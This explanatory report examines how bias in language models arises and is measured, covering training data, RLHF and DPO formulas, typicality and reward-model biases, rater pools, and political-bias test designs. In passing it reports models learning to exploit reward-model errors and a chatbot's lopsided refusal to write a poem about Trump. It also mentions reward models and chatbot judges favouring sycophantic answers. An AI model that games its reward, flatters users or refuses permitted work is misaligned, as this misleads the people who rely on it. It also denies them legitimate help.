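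The other four use human judgments as their reference. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the researchers gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English and recorded which adjectives the models associated with the writers. The models' adjectives for the writers of African American English were more negative than those Americans chose for African Americans in any of a series of studies going back to 1933.

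But the people in those studies answered direct questions about African Americans, while the models were given only text in a dialect. When Hofmann and colleagues made a closer comparison by asking the models directly, four of the five gave adjectives more positive than those in any of the human studies. People may also judge a dialect more harshly than they would admit when asked about race, so the human studies can't show whether the models' hidden bias is unusually strong.

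Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the essay it had just written, with an effect size of 3.8, far larger than in similar experiments on people. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. Repeated answers from one model probably vary less than answers from many people, so the same change of opinion would produce a larger effect size for the model. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, dispute that cognitive dissonance explains the result, pointing out that any such effect depends on the text already in the conversation.

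*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) describes tests in which models chose which of two faces looked more competent or trustworthy. The researchers counted how often a model picked the face that people would usually rate higher and compared this with chance. This shows whether a model shares a human bias, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's bias is stronger than people's.

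The strongest comparison with people comes from *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on the same 22 dilemmas. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, most models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, which people did not. Such results can be fragile. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments.

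Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) tested 56 models for favouring their own group and disparaging others. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, they concluded that the models' biases were about as strong as people's.

Even a reliable difference between models and people would not show that training amplified a skew. A model that copied the invented corpus exactly, with its 88/12 split, would look far more biased than the evenly divided people, even though the whole skew arose before training.

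Marin-Llobet and colleagues have better support for their conclusion that cleaner data would not be enough. They cite evidence that models develop biases towards invented social groups, which can't come from existing prejudice against those groups. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases they found probably came from fine-tuning the models to be chatbots. If so, cleaning the pretraining corpus would do little to remove them.

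## How human ratings select among a model's answers

Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its corpus. Preference training aims instead to increase the frequency of answers that raters like. It selects among a model's answers much as a filter selects among web pages.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Mozilla's combination of example answers, rankings and a reward model is the standard method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it mathematically. The reference model, written π_ref, is the model trained on the example answers.

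The reference model writes two answers to each of many prompts. Asked to suggest a drink, it might propose coffee in one answer and tea in the other. A rater picks the better answer, and the reward model learns to give each answer y a score r(y) that predicts such choices:

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.2 higher should win about 55% of the time, and one that scores 1 higher should win 73%.

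The developers then adjust the language model, π, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. The number β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. The best possible solution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The exponential is another selection weight. It multiplies the share of each kind of answer, just as w₁ to w₄ multiplied the share of each kind of text.

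Because the formula divides the reward by β before taking the exponential, a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers use bullet points, and raters choosing between two answers that are otherwise equal prefer the one with bullet points 55% of the time.

| β | Weight favouring bullet points | Share of answers with bullet points |
|---|---|---|
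| No preference training | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 76% |

Xiao and colleagues used these three values of β in their experiments. The table assumes a perfect reward model and training that reaches the optimum. In practice, developers often stop training early, partly because a model trained for too long learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same optimum but learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

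### How minority preferences disappear

With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring answer. If 51% of raters prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, it always suggests coffee.

The penalty prevents this, but it carries over the reference model's own skew. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time, 70% of raters prefer tea, and the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With β = 1, the odds of coffee become 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, so the trained model still suggests coffee 79% of the time, even though most raters prefer tea.

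Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model almost never gives an answer, even a strong preference among raters may not make it common, and if the answer's probability is zero, no finite reward can raise it. When they drew pairs of answers from a version of Llama 2, the reference model often assigned nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer. The reward model's preferences were much more even.

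A lopsided ratio between the probabilities of two particular answers does not show that minority opinions have vanished. As Xiao and colleagues note, longer answers have much lower probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. There are also countless ways to word an opinion, so the ratio may be a poor measure of how often the model expresses each one.

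One proposal is to replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the model gives each answer in proportion to its support among raters. The simplest version made one small model produce near-gibberish. Another version, which applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model, reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for one model and 41% for another.

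Giving each answer as often as raters choose it is a sensible goal for only some questions. It makes sense for questions of taste, such as which drink is best, but if 10% of raters pick the wrong answer to a sum, a good model should not give that answer 10% of the time.

### Typicality bias

Raters may also prefer whatever sounds familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this typicality bias makes chatbots repetitive. They model the reward as an answer's true merit plus a bonus for being likely under the reference model:

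r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

The number α measures how much raters value typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels and the model raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α/β = 2, it cubes them, so a 70/30 split becomes 0.343 to 0.027, or about 93/7, and the 88/12 split in the invented corpus becomes 99.7/0.3. This resembles sampling at a temperature of one-third, except that it applies to whole answers and training builds it into the model.

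Typicality bias therefore amplifies skews that arose earlier. A view can become more dominant because answers expressing it sound more familiar, even if raters do not favour the view itself.

#### The evidence for α

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where the answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was usually also rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

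These values can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be 1.03, and a 70/30 split would become 70.5/29.5. The effect would be larger for short answers such as jokes, but α/β = 2 is an illustration, not an estimate.

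Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A typical answer may be clearer or better organised than an unusual one, so raters could reasonably judge it more helpful.

In four more preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answer was the more likely one under the base model in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the datasets, so the preference is not unique to people. These comparisons did not control for correctness.

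The paper's remedy is to ask a chatbot for several answers with their probabilities. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one about a mugging every time, but it gave five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, this method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it repeatedly chose a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked for a distribution instead, its probabilities were close to each state's frequency in the open corpus RedPajama, so the model evidently retains some of the lost variety.

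#### A challenge from earlier in post-training

If typicality bias were the main cause of repetitive answers, most of the variety should disappear during preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this on Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy after each training stage. In the reasoning version, imitating example answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity and preference training removed 4%. In the version that answers directly, imitation removed 38% and preference training removed 23%.

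Some variety was lost before the model learned from any comparisons, so raters' preferences cannot explain that loss. A simpler explanation is that the example answers were uniform. Two other models wrote all the examples for the reasoning version. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments in which models that fitted their post-training data more closely gave less varied answers.

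The Olmo results are weaker evidence about human raters because a GPT model judged some of the comparisons. They also don't rule out that typicality bias matters more in models whose developers rely heavily on human ratings.

### What reward models learn to prefer

A reward model can also misrepresent raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models for five features that they might mistake for quality: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. They compared the reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature.

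People were slightly less likely to choose answers with the features (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to choose them (+0.36). The reward models' choices differed from those of the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

Lists were an exception because people and reward models both strongly preferred them, so the models' preference reflects the raters' taste more than an error in learning it. People and reward models also had similar preferences about sycophancy overall, although they often disagreed on individual pairs of answers. But commercial chatbots acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

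To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. They conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances like these into strong preferences.

That is plausible, but the training pairs differed in many ways besides the feature in question, while the test pairs differed only in that feature. Some of the labels may also not come from humans, since Zhang and colleagues classify this dataset as a hybrid.

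The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% after they were trained with additional examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. Disagreement about sycophancy and lists increased slightly because the models had not been overvaluing those features.

#### Newer reward models

Later reward models have some of the same faults and some new ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, favoured short answers instead and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

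All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. On questions they could otherwise get right, the models also favoured a user's incorrect suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to the styles of particular model families. To measure how much an answer sounds like a given language model, they calculated how much more likely each of 4,800 chatbot answers was under that model than under nine others from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

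A reward model with such a preference could teach a chatbot to imitate another company's chatbot, even if no rater wanted that. The correlations don't prove that style causes the higher rewards, though. If one family gives better answers, even an unbiased reward model will tend to give higher rewards to answers that sound like that family's.

### Who the raters are

Developers publish little about their raters. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) describe them as typically young and living in the Global South, and cite reports that many are underpaid and stressed. One of these reports is a 2023 *Time* story about OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. The story does not establish who compared ChatGPT's answers.

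Researchers who imitate the rating process recruit very different raters. Juzek and Ward recruited 90% of their participants from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, while Bharadwaj and colleagues hired people in the United States and Britain for most of their comparisons. In some datasets the rater is another language model. Murthy, Ullman and Hu found in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) that models trained on preferences generally showed less conceptual diversity than similar models without such training. In four of the five pairs they compared, the preference training used AI feedback.

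Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which trained raters disagreed with each other or with the researchers on 23% to 37% of comparisons. They list social and cultural background, personal bias, and ambiguous questions among the causes, but the overall rates don't show how much each contributes.

The make-up of the rater pool could matter a great deal if groups differ in their preferences. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another prefer answer A to answer B. A wins 52% of comparisons if the first group supplies 80% of the raters, but only 40% if the groups are equally large. For a model that starts out giving the two answers equally often, with β = 0.1, switching from the first mix of raters to the second would reduce A's share of the output from 69% to 2%.

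### The "delve" hypothesis

The best-known claim about raters' backgrounds concerns the word "delve". The frequency of "delves" in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, rose from 0.2 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.4 in early 2024, after many scientists had begun writing with ChatGPT. That April, Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT had picked up the word from African raters, because "delve" is more common in varieties such as Nigerian English.

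African raters' preferences could explain ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" only if these raters compared many of its answers, the word is more common in their English than in other varieties, and they preferred answers containing it. The first condition is plausible, but there is too little public information about OpenAI's raters to confirm it.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tested whether "delve" and 20 other words typical of ChatGPT are especially common in any variety of English. They used the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries, and found no such variety. However, most of the collections contain only about a million words. A word that occurs once or twice per million might appear a few times or not at all, so the corpus could easily miss a real difference.

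They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants tended to prefer the other abstract. This is evidence against a general liking for the word, but not strong evidence about the raters who trained ChatGPT. By 2024, some participants probably associated "delve" with AI. The abstracts with these words may also have been worse because the researchers had made ChatGPT include them.

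The 2025 experiment used mostly African participants and a better method. Juzek and Ward first identified words that Llama used more after post-training than before, such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They then generated many abstracts from the same notes and paired abstracts containing many of these words with abstracts containing few. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. With β = 0.1, this small preference would multiply the odds of the model writing such an abstract by 2.6.

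Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Their second analysis accounts for repeated ratings but tests whether the share differs from zero instead of one-half. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

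Even a solid result would not confirm Hern's explanation. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing "delve" because people had become suspicious of the word. They also had no comparison group from elsewhere, so Americans might like these words just as much. The researchers say the link to raters' dialects remains unsubstantiated.

Other explanations don't involve African influence. Hurried raters anywhere might treat formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. Young raters might favour words that were already spreading, and nearly all of these words were spreading before ChatGPT. A model can also learn patterns directly from texts used in post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training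 data.

A fairer test would give the same pairs of texts to raters in Nigeria, Kenya, India, Britain and the United States, and pay some of them to work quickly. Some raters may have heard the story about "delve", so the test would also need to include words whose overuse is not well known.

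## How tests and readers affect the bias that is found

Raters choose among a model's answers during training, and testers later choose which questions to ask, what form the answers may take, what to compare them with and which results to publish. The testers' choices can change the size, and sometimes the direction, of the reported bias even if the model stays the same.

### Three ways to test one question

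Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model leans towards abolishing the death penalty in the United States.

One way to test for bias is to compare the probabilities a model gives to a pair of sentences, such as "The United States should abolish the death penalty" and "The United States should keep the death penalty". This works even on base models, which often don't answer questions. But the probability of a sentence depends on how often people write it, and people who want to change a law have more reason to write about it than people who are content with it. The probability also depends on wording. "Keep the death penalty" and "retain capital punishment" mean the same thing but are unlikely to be equally common.

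Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, made a more controlled comparison by changing only the name in each sentence. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. On average, the models rated the same sentences more favourably when the politician named was from the left or centre than when the politician was from the right or far right. The test does not measure how the models would answer questions about policy, such as the death penalty.

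In a forced-choice test, the model has to agree or disagree with a statement. The answers are easy to count and compare with those of people who took the same survey. However, the format can't record "it depends", and a model may favour one response whatever the question, as Cheung and colleagues found with "no". A model that tends to answer "no" would seem to support the death penalty when asked whether to abolish it, and to oppose it when asked whether to keep it.

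Free answers are closest to what users see, and they show which arguments a model leaves out. They may reflect a guardrail or a company's hidden instructions as well as the model's training. The main difficulty is scoring them, because human readers have political views of their own and models used as judges can be skewed too. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A judge with this tendency would often find a left-leaning bias in answers that had none. The models also correctly identified far-left content only 19.2% of the time and far-right content only 2.0% of the time.

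### How forcing a choice changes the answer

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, compared language models' forced and free answers to the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It places respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four responses.

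When the prompt did not force a choice, the models often did not pick any of the offered responses. The most compliant of the ten models chose one for 76% of the statements, and four models never did. The researchers read 100 of the answers that made no valid choice. Of these, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals, so forcing a choice often turned a balanced answer into a partisan one.

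Small changes in wording also affected the size of the measured bias. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 (further left) and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4 (more libertarian). This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. But both models that the researchers tested this way, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model, came out as left-wing and libertarian under all ten wordings.

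The researchers then asked these two models to take a clear stance in a longer text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in the longer texts on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Most of these changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and towards libertarian views on social ones. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so part of the shift may reflect a general tendency to disagree in longer texts. If so, its political direction would depend on which side's views the statements express.

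*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites David Rozado's finding that different questionnaires place models on the same side of politics. This reasonably supports using the test to measure the direction of a model's lean, but it does not show how strongly the model leans in normal use.

The form of a request still matters in more recent models. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) asked models the same 50 policy questions in three ways. When told to argue for a side, every model did so faithfully, regardless of its default position. When the question was hypothetical, the models' own positions affected their answers. When a user wanted advice on a real decision, the models' positions had about as much influence as in the hypothetical case, but the models followed the user's stated preference less.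 A tester who asked only for essays for and against each policy would have found almost no bias.

Forced-choice results may also partly measure how easily a chatbot can be pushed into choosing an answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that the guardrails against taking sides were easy to get around in all except Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

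### What readers perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies questions on 30 political topics, then had Americans judge the answers for slant without telling them which models wrote them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations in head-to-head comparisons.

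In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that readers perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one. Readers rated Google's models the least slanted and perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's. In one answer that readers considered left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty on grounds of fairness and did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

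Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, and readers generally preferred balanced answers. Hall describes a later run of the study in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. In that run, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted higher in quality than answers that favoured their own side.

This method measures how Americans perceive the answers, which is useful for a company that wants both parties to trust its product. It doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers mostly chose topics where people disagree about values, and Hall acknowledges that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a right one slanted.

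### One-sided answers and party positions

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* asked six models political questions and counted how often an answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
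| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built Arya on "conservative principles". Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. The test counts this as balance, although many people would think that some positions don't deserve an argument in their favour.

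Grok's results differ greatly between tests. In Hall's later run, in the late summer of 2025, readers rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. That year, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in an automated test by Anthropic, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right in a May 2026 study by Forum AI, which used questions about the news. These studies tested different versions of Grok with different questions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but none of them alone can establish that Grok is left-wing or right-wing.

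In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared models with political parties instead. They used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government-funded tool that helps voters find parties they agree with. Each model had to answer "yes", "neutral" or "no" to 38 statements on which the parties had published positions. An answer scored 1 if it matched a party's position, 0 if it was the opposite and 0.5 if only one of the two was neutral. A model's agreement with a party was its average score across the statements.

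The researchers placed each model on a left-right scale by imagining a parliament in which the five main parties held seats in proportion to the model's agreement with them. They gave the parties values from −1 to 1 in the order they sit in the real parliament: the Left, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD. Every model came out left of the midpoint. The smallest models were on average 9% of the way from the midpoint to the left end, and the largest were 22%.

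The choice of scale affects these numbers. This scale puts the Greens in the middle, so agreeing with them counts as centrist, although the paper calls them centre-left. The real parliament leans right on this scale, so the models look further left when compared with the parliament than with the midpoint. The language of the test also affects the results. One model answered "neutral" to 21 of the statements in German and to none in English.

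The three studies measured different things. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked whether Americans notice a slant, the *Post* asked whether answers omit one side's arguments, and Exler and colleagues asked which German parties a model agrees with when it has to choose. A model could agree with the Greens on nearly every statement and still give both sides whenever a user asks an open question. The *Post*'s method would rate that model as balanced, even though a comparison with party positions would place it close to the Greens.

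### New plans and existing plans

In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo published a study of how chatbots respond to the same policy when it is new and when it is already in place. In one example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the staffer says that the pause is already policy and asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

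The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented every combination once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots supported existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34% of the time. A tester who described every plan as new would therefore conclude that chatbots usually oppose these policies, even though they usually support the same policies when described as existing.

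DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. The figure of 7.5 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Support for existing plans was only about twice as likely (70/34). Even the odds ratio is about 4.5 if one calculates it from the two averages:

(0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66) ≈ 4.5

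The published figure probably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios, which tends to give a larger ratio.

The two versions differ in more than wording. Repealing a policy can be expensive or disruptive, and the fact that someone adopted it is some evidence in its favour, so a sensible adviser might treat the two cases differently, as people do. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a town layout lower when it was planned than when the same layout already existed. The chatbots' preference is clearly a bias if only the trade-off should matter, but it may not be one relative to human judgment. Röttger and colleagues' rewordings are stronger evidence that wording alone can change a result, because swapping "state" for "perceive" changes no facts about the policy.

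### The public and the experts as references

Even when testers agree on the prompts and the scoring, how much bias they find can depend on what they compare the model with, as with Gallup's question about crime. Suppose that 60% of a country's adults and 97% of its climate scientists agree that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. A chatbot that agrees in 97 of 100 conversations is biased by 37 percentage points relative to the public but unbiased relative to the scientists.

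If one party's supporters are more likely to accept the scientists' view, readers may also see the chatbot's answers as partisan. The scientists' view is still the better reference here because the question is factual. On a question about values, such as how much today's taxpayers should sacrifice for future generations, scientists would have no special authority, and public opinion might be the better reference.

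A model that differs from the public in the same direction as experts do isn't necessarily accurate, because it may go further than the experts. *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis, describes a tendency of language models to exaggerate the effects of climate change compared with expert consensus. Testers therefore need to compare a model's answers with the experts' actual estimates.

### Which outputs people share

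Most people who don't test chatbots themselves learn about bias from screenshots and headlines, which are also selected. In early 2023, a claim spread on Twitter that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed the claim in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write about Trump too, so the screenshots, though accurate when taken, were out of date.

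Sharing also exaggerates how common an output is. Suppose a chatbot refuses such a request once in 100 attempts, and users are 100 times as likely to post a refusal as an ordinary poem. About half of the posts will then show refusals, even though the actual refusal rate is 1%. The factor of 100 is invented, and the real one can't be worked out from the Trump poem, because a viral screenshot doesn't show how many people got an ordinary answer and posted nothing.

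News reports can be similarly selective. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* says that all the chatbots in the *Post*'s test leaned left. This is technically true of Gemini, whose one-sided answers all leaned left, but only 7% of its answers were one-sided.

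## Which stage of training introduces a bias

Two studies trace chatbot biases to different stages of training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, conclude that biases emerge early in pretraining and that developers need to intervene there. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Developers would have to change the pretraining corpus if every bias emerged in pretraining, but cleaning it would achieve little if they all originated in post-training.

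### Stereotypes during pretraining

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), mainly from two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The main tests used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length.

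In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly steady through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training. Another run from the same starting parameters had more frequent checkpoints. In that run, the score on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs, rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of the full pretraining run.

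A rising score does not always mean a growing bias. In that run, the score for pairs about social class and occupation rose from 47% to 71%, but the score for pairs about religion rose from 21% to 41%, which brought it closer to an even split.

To see whether the preferences came from the corpus, the researchers measured how strongly it associates the words in each pair. They used pointwise mutual information:

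PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v))]

If "Italy" and "lazy" appear within 40 words of each other four times as often as chance would predict, their PMI is 2. The corpus favours the stereotype when this PMI is higher than the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent". From step 2,000 onwards, the models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence in a pair more strongly when the corpus favoured the stereotype more strongly. This held after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation is consistent with pretraining mostly copying the frequencies in the corpus, but cannot prove it.

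Yahia and colleagues also added noise to the words that name a group, which disrupted the model's preference, and then restored the model's internal activity at one point to see how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained version, activity copied from a base model restored the preference about as well as the version's own activity. Post-training therefore seems to have left the mechanism in place, though it changed the strength of some stereotypes. Preferences about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

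#### Random seeds and data recipes

Training involves chance, so the researchers compared ten small Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The highest and lowest scores for physical appearance were 19 points apart, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap amounts to 14 pairs.

They also compared 25 models trained on different data recipes. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. On StereoSet, a similar test, the same filter raised the score for both corpora, by 2 points and 1 point.

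Some of these changes are probably noise. If the models vary as much between seeds as the Pythia models did, the difference between two runs on the same data would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Chance could easily explain the fall of 1.9 points, but it is a less likely explanation for the rise of 3.7. Either way, developers cannot assume that a filter that reduces stereotypes in one corpus will also reduce them in another.

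### Political content in training data

Pretraining could also give a model political views. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of the training data for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. The imbalance was larger in Olmo 3's post-training data, with a factor of 6.3 in the example answers and 4.5 in the preference data.

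The researchers then compared the stances in each dataset with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. The correlation between Olmo 3's base model and its main pretraining corpus was 0.92, which suggests the pattern was there before post-training.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each is based on only eight issues, and the pretraining corpora are so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's stances would probably correlate with a corpus it had never seen. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

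A correlation also doesn't measure how strong a model's views are. If post-training doubled the strength of every stance, the correlation would stay the same. *How far can bias go?* (2024), a study of an earlier OLMo model, shows that the pattern of a bias can match the corpus while its level differs. It reports that the base model's associations between women and particular occupations closely followed the corpus, but that its output underrepresented women in every occupation relative to the corpus.

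### Countries before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Their prompts described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. They scored each model by the natural logarithm of its odds of siding with China, averaged over both orders of the countries, so a score of zero means no preference.

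The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Qwen also favoured an invented country called Zhaodong and disfavoured another called Bretherland, so its bias did not come only from facts about real countries.

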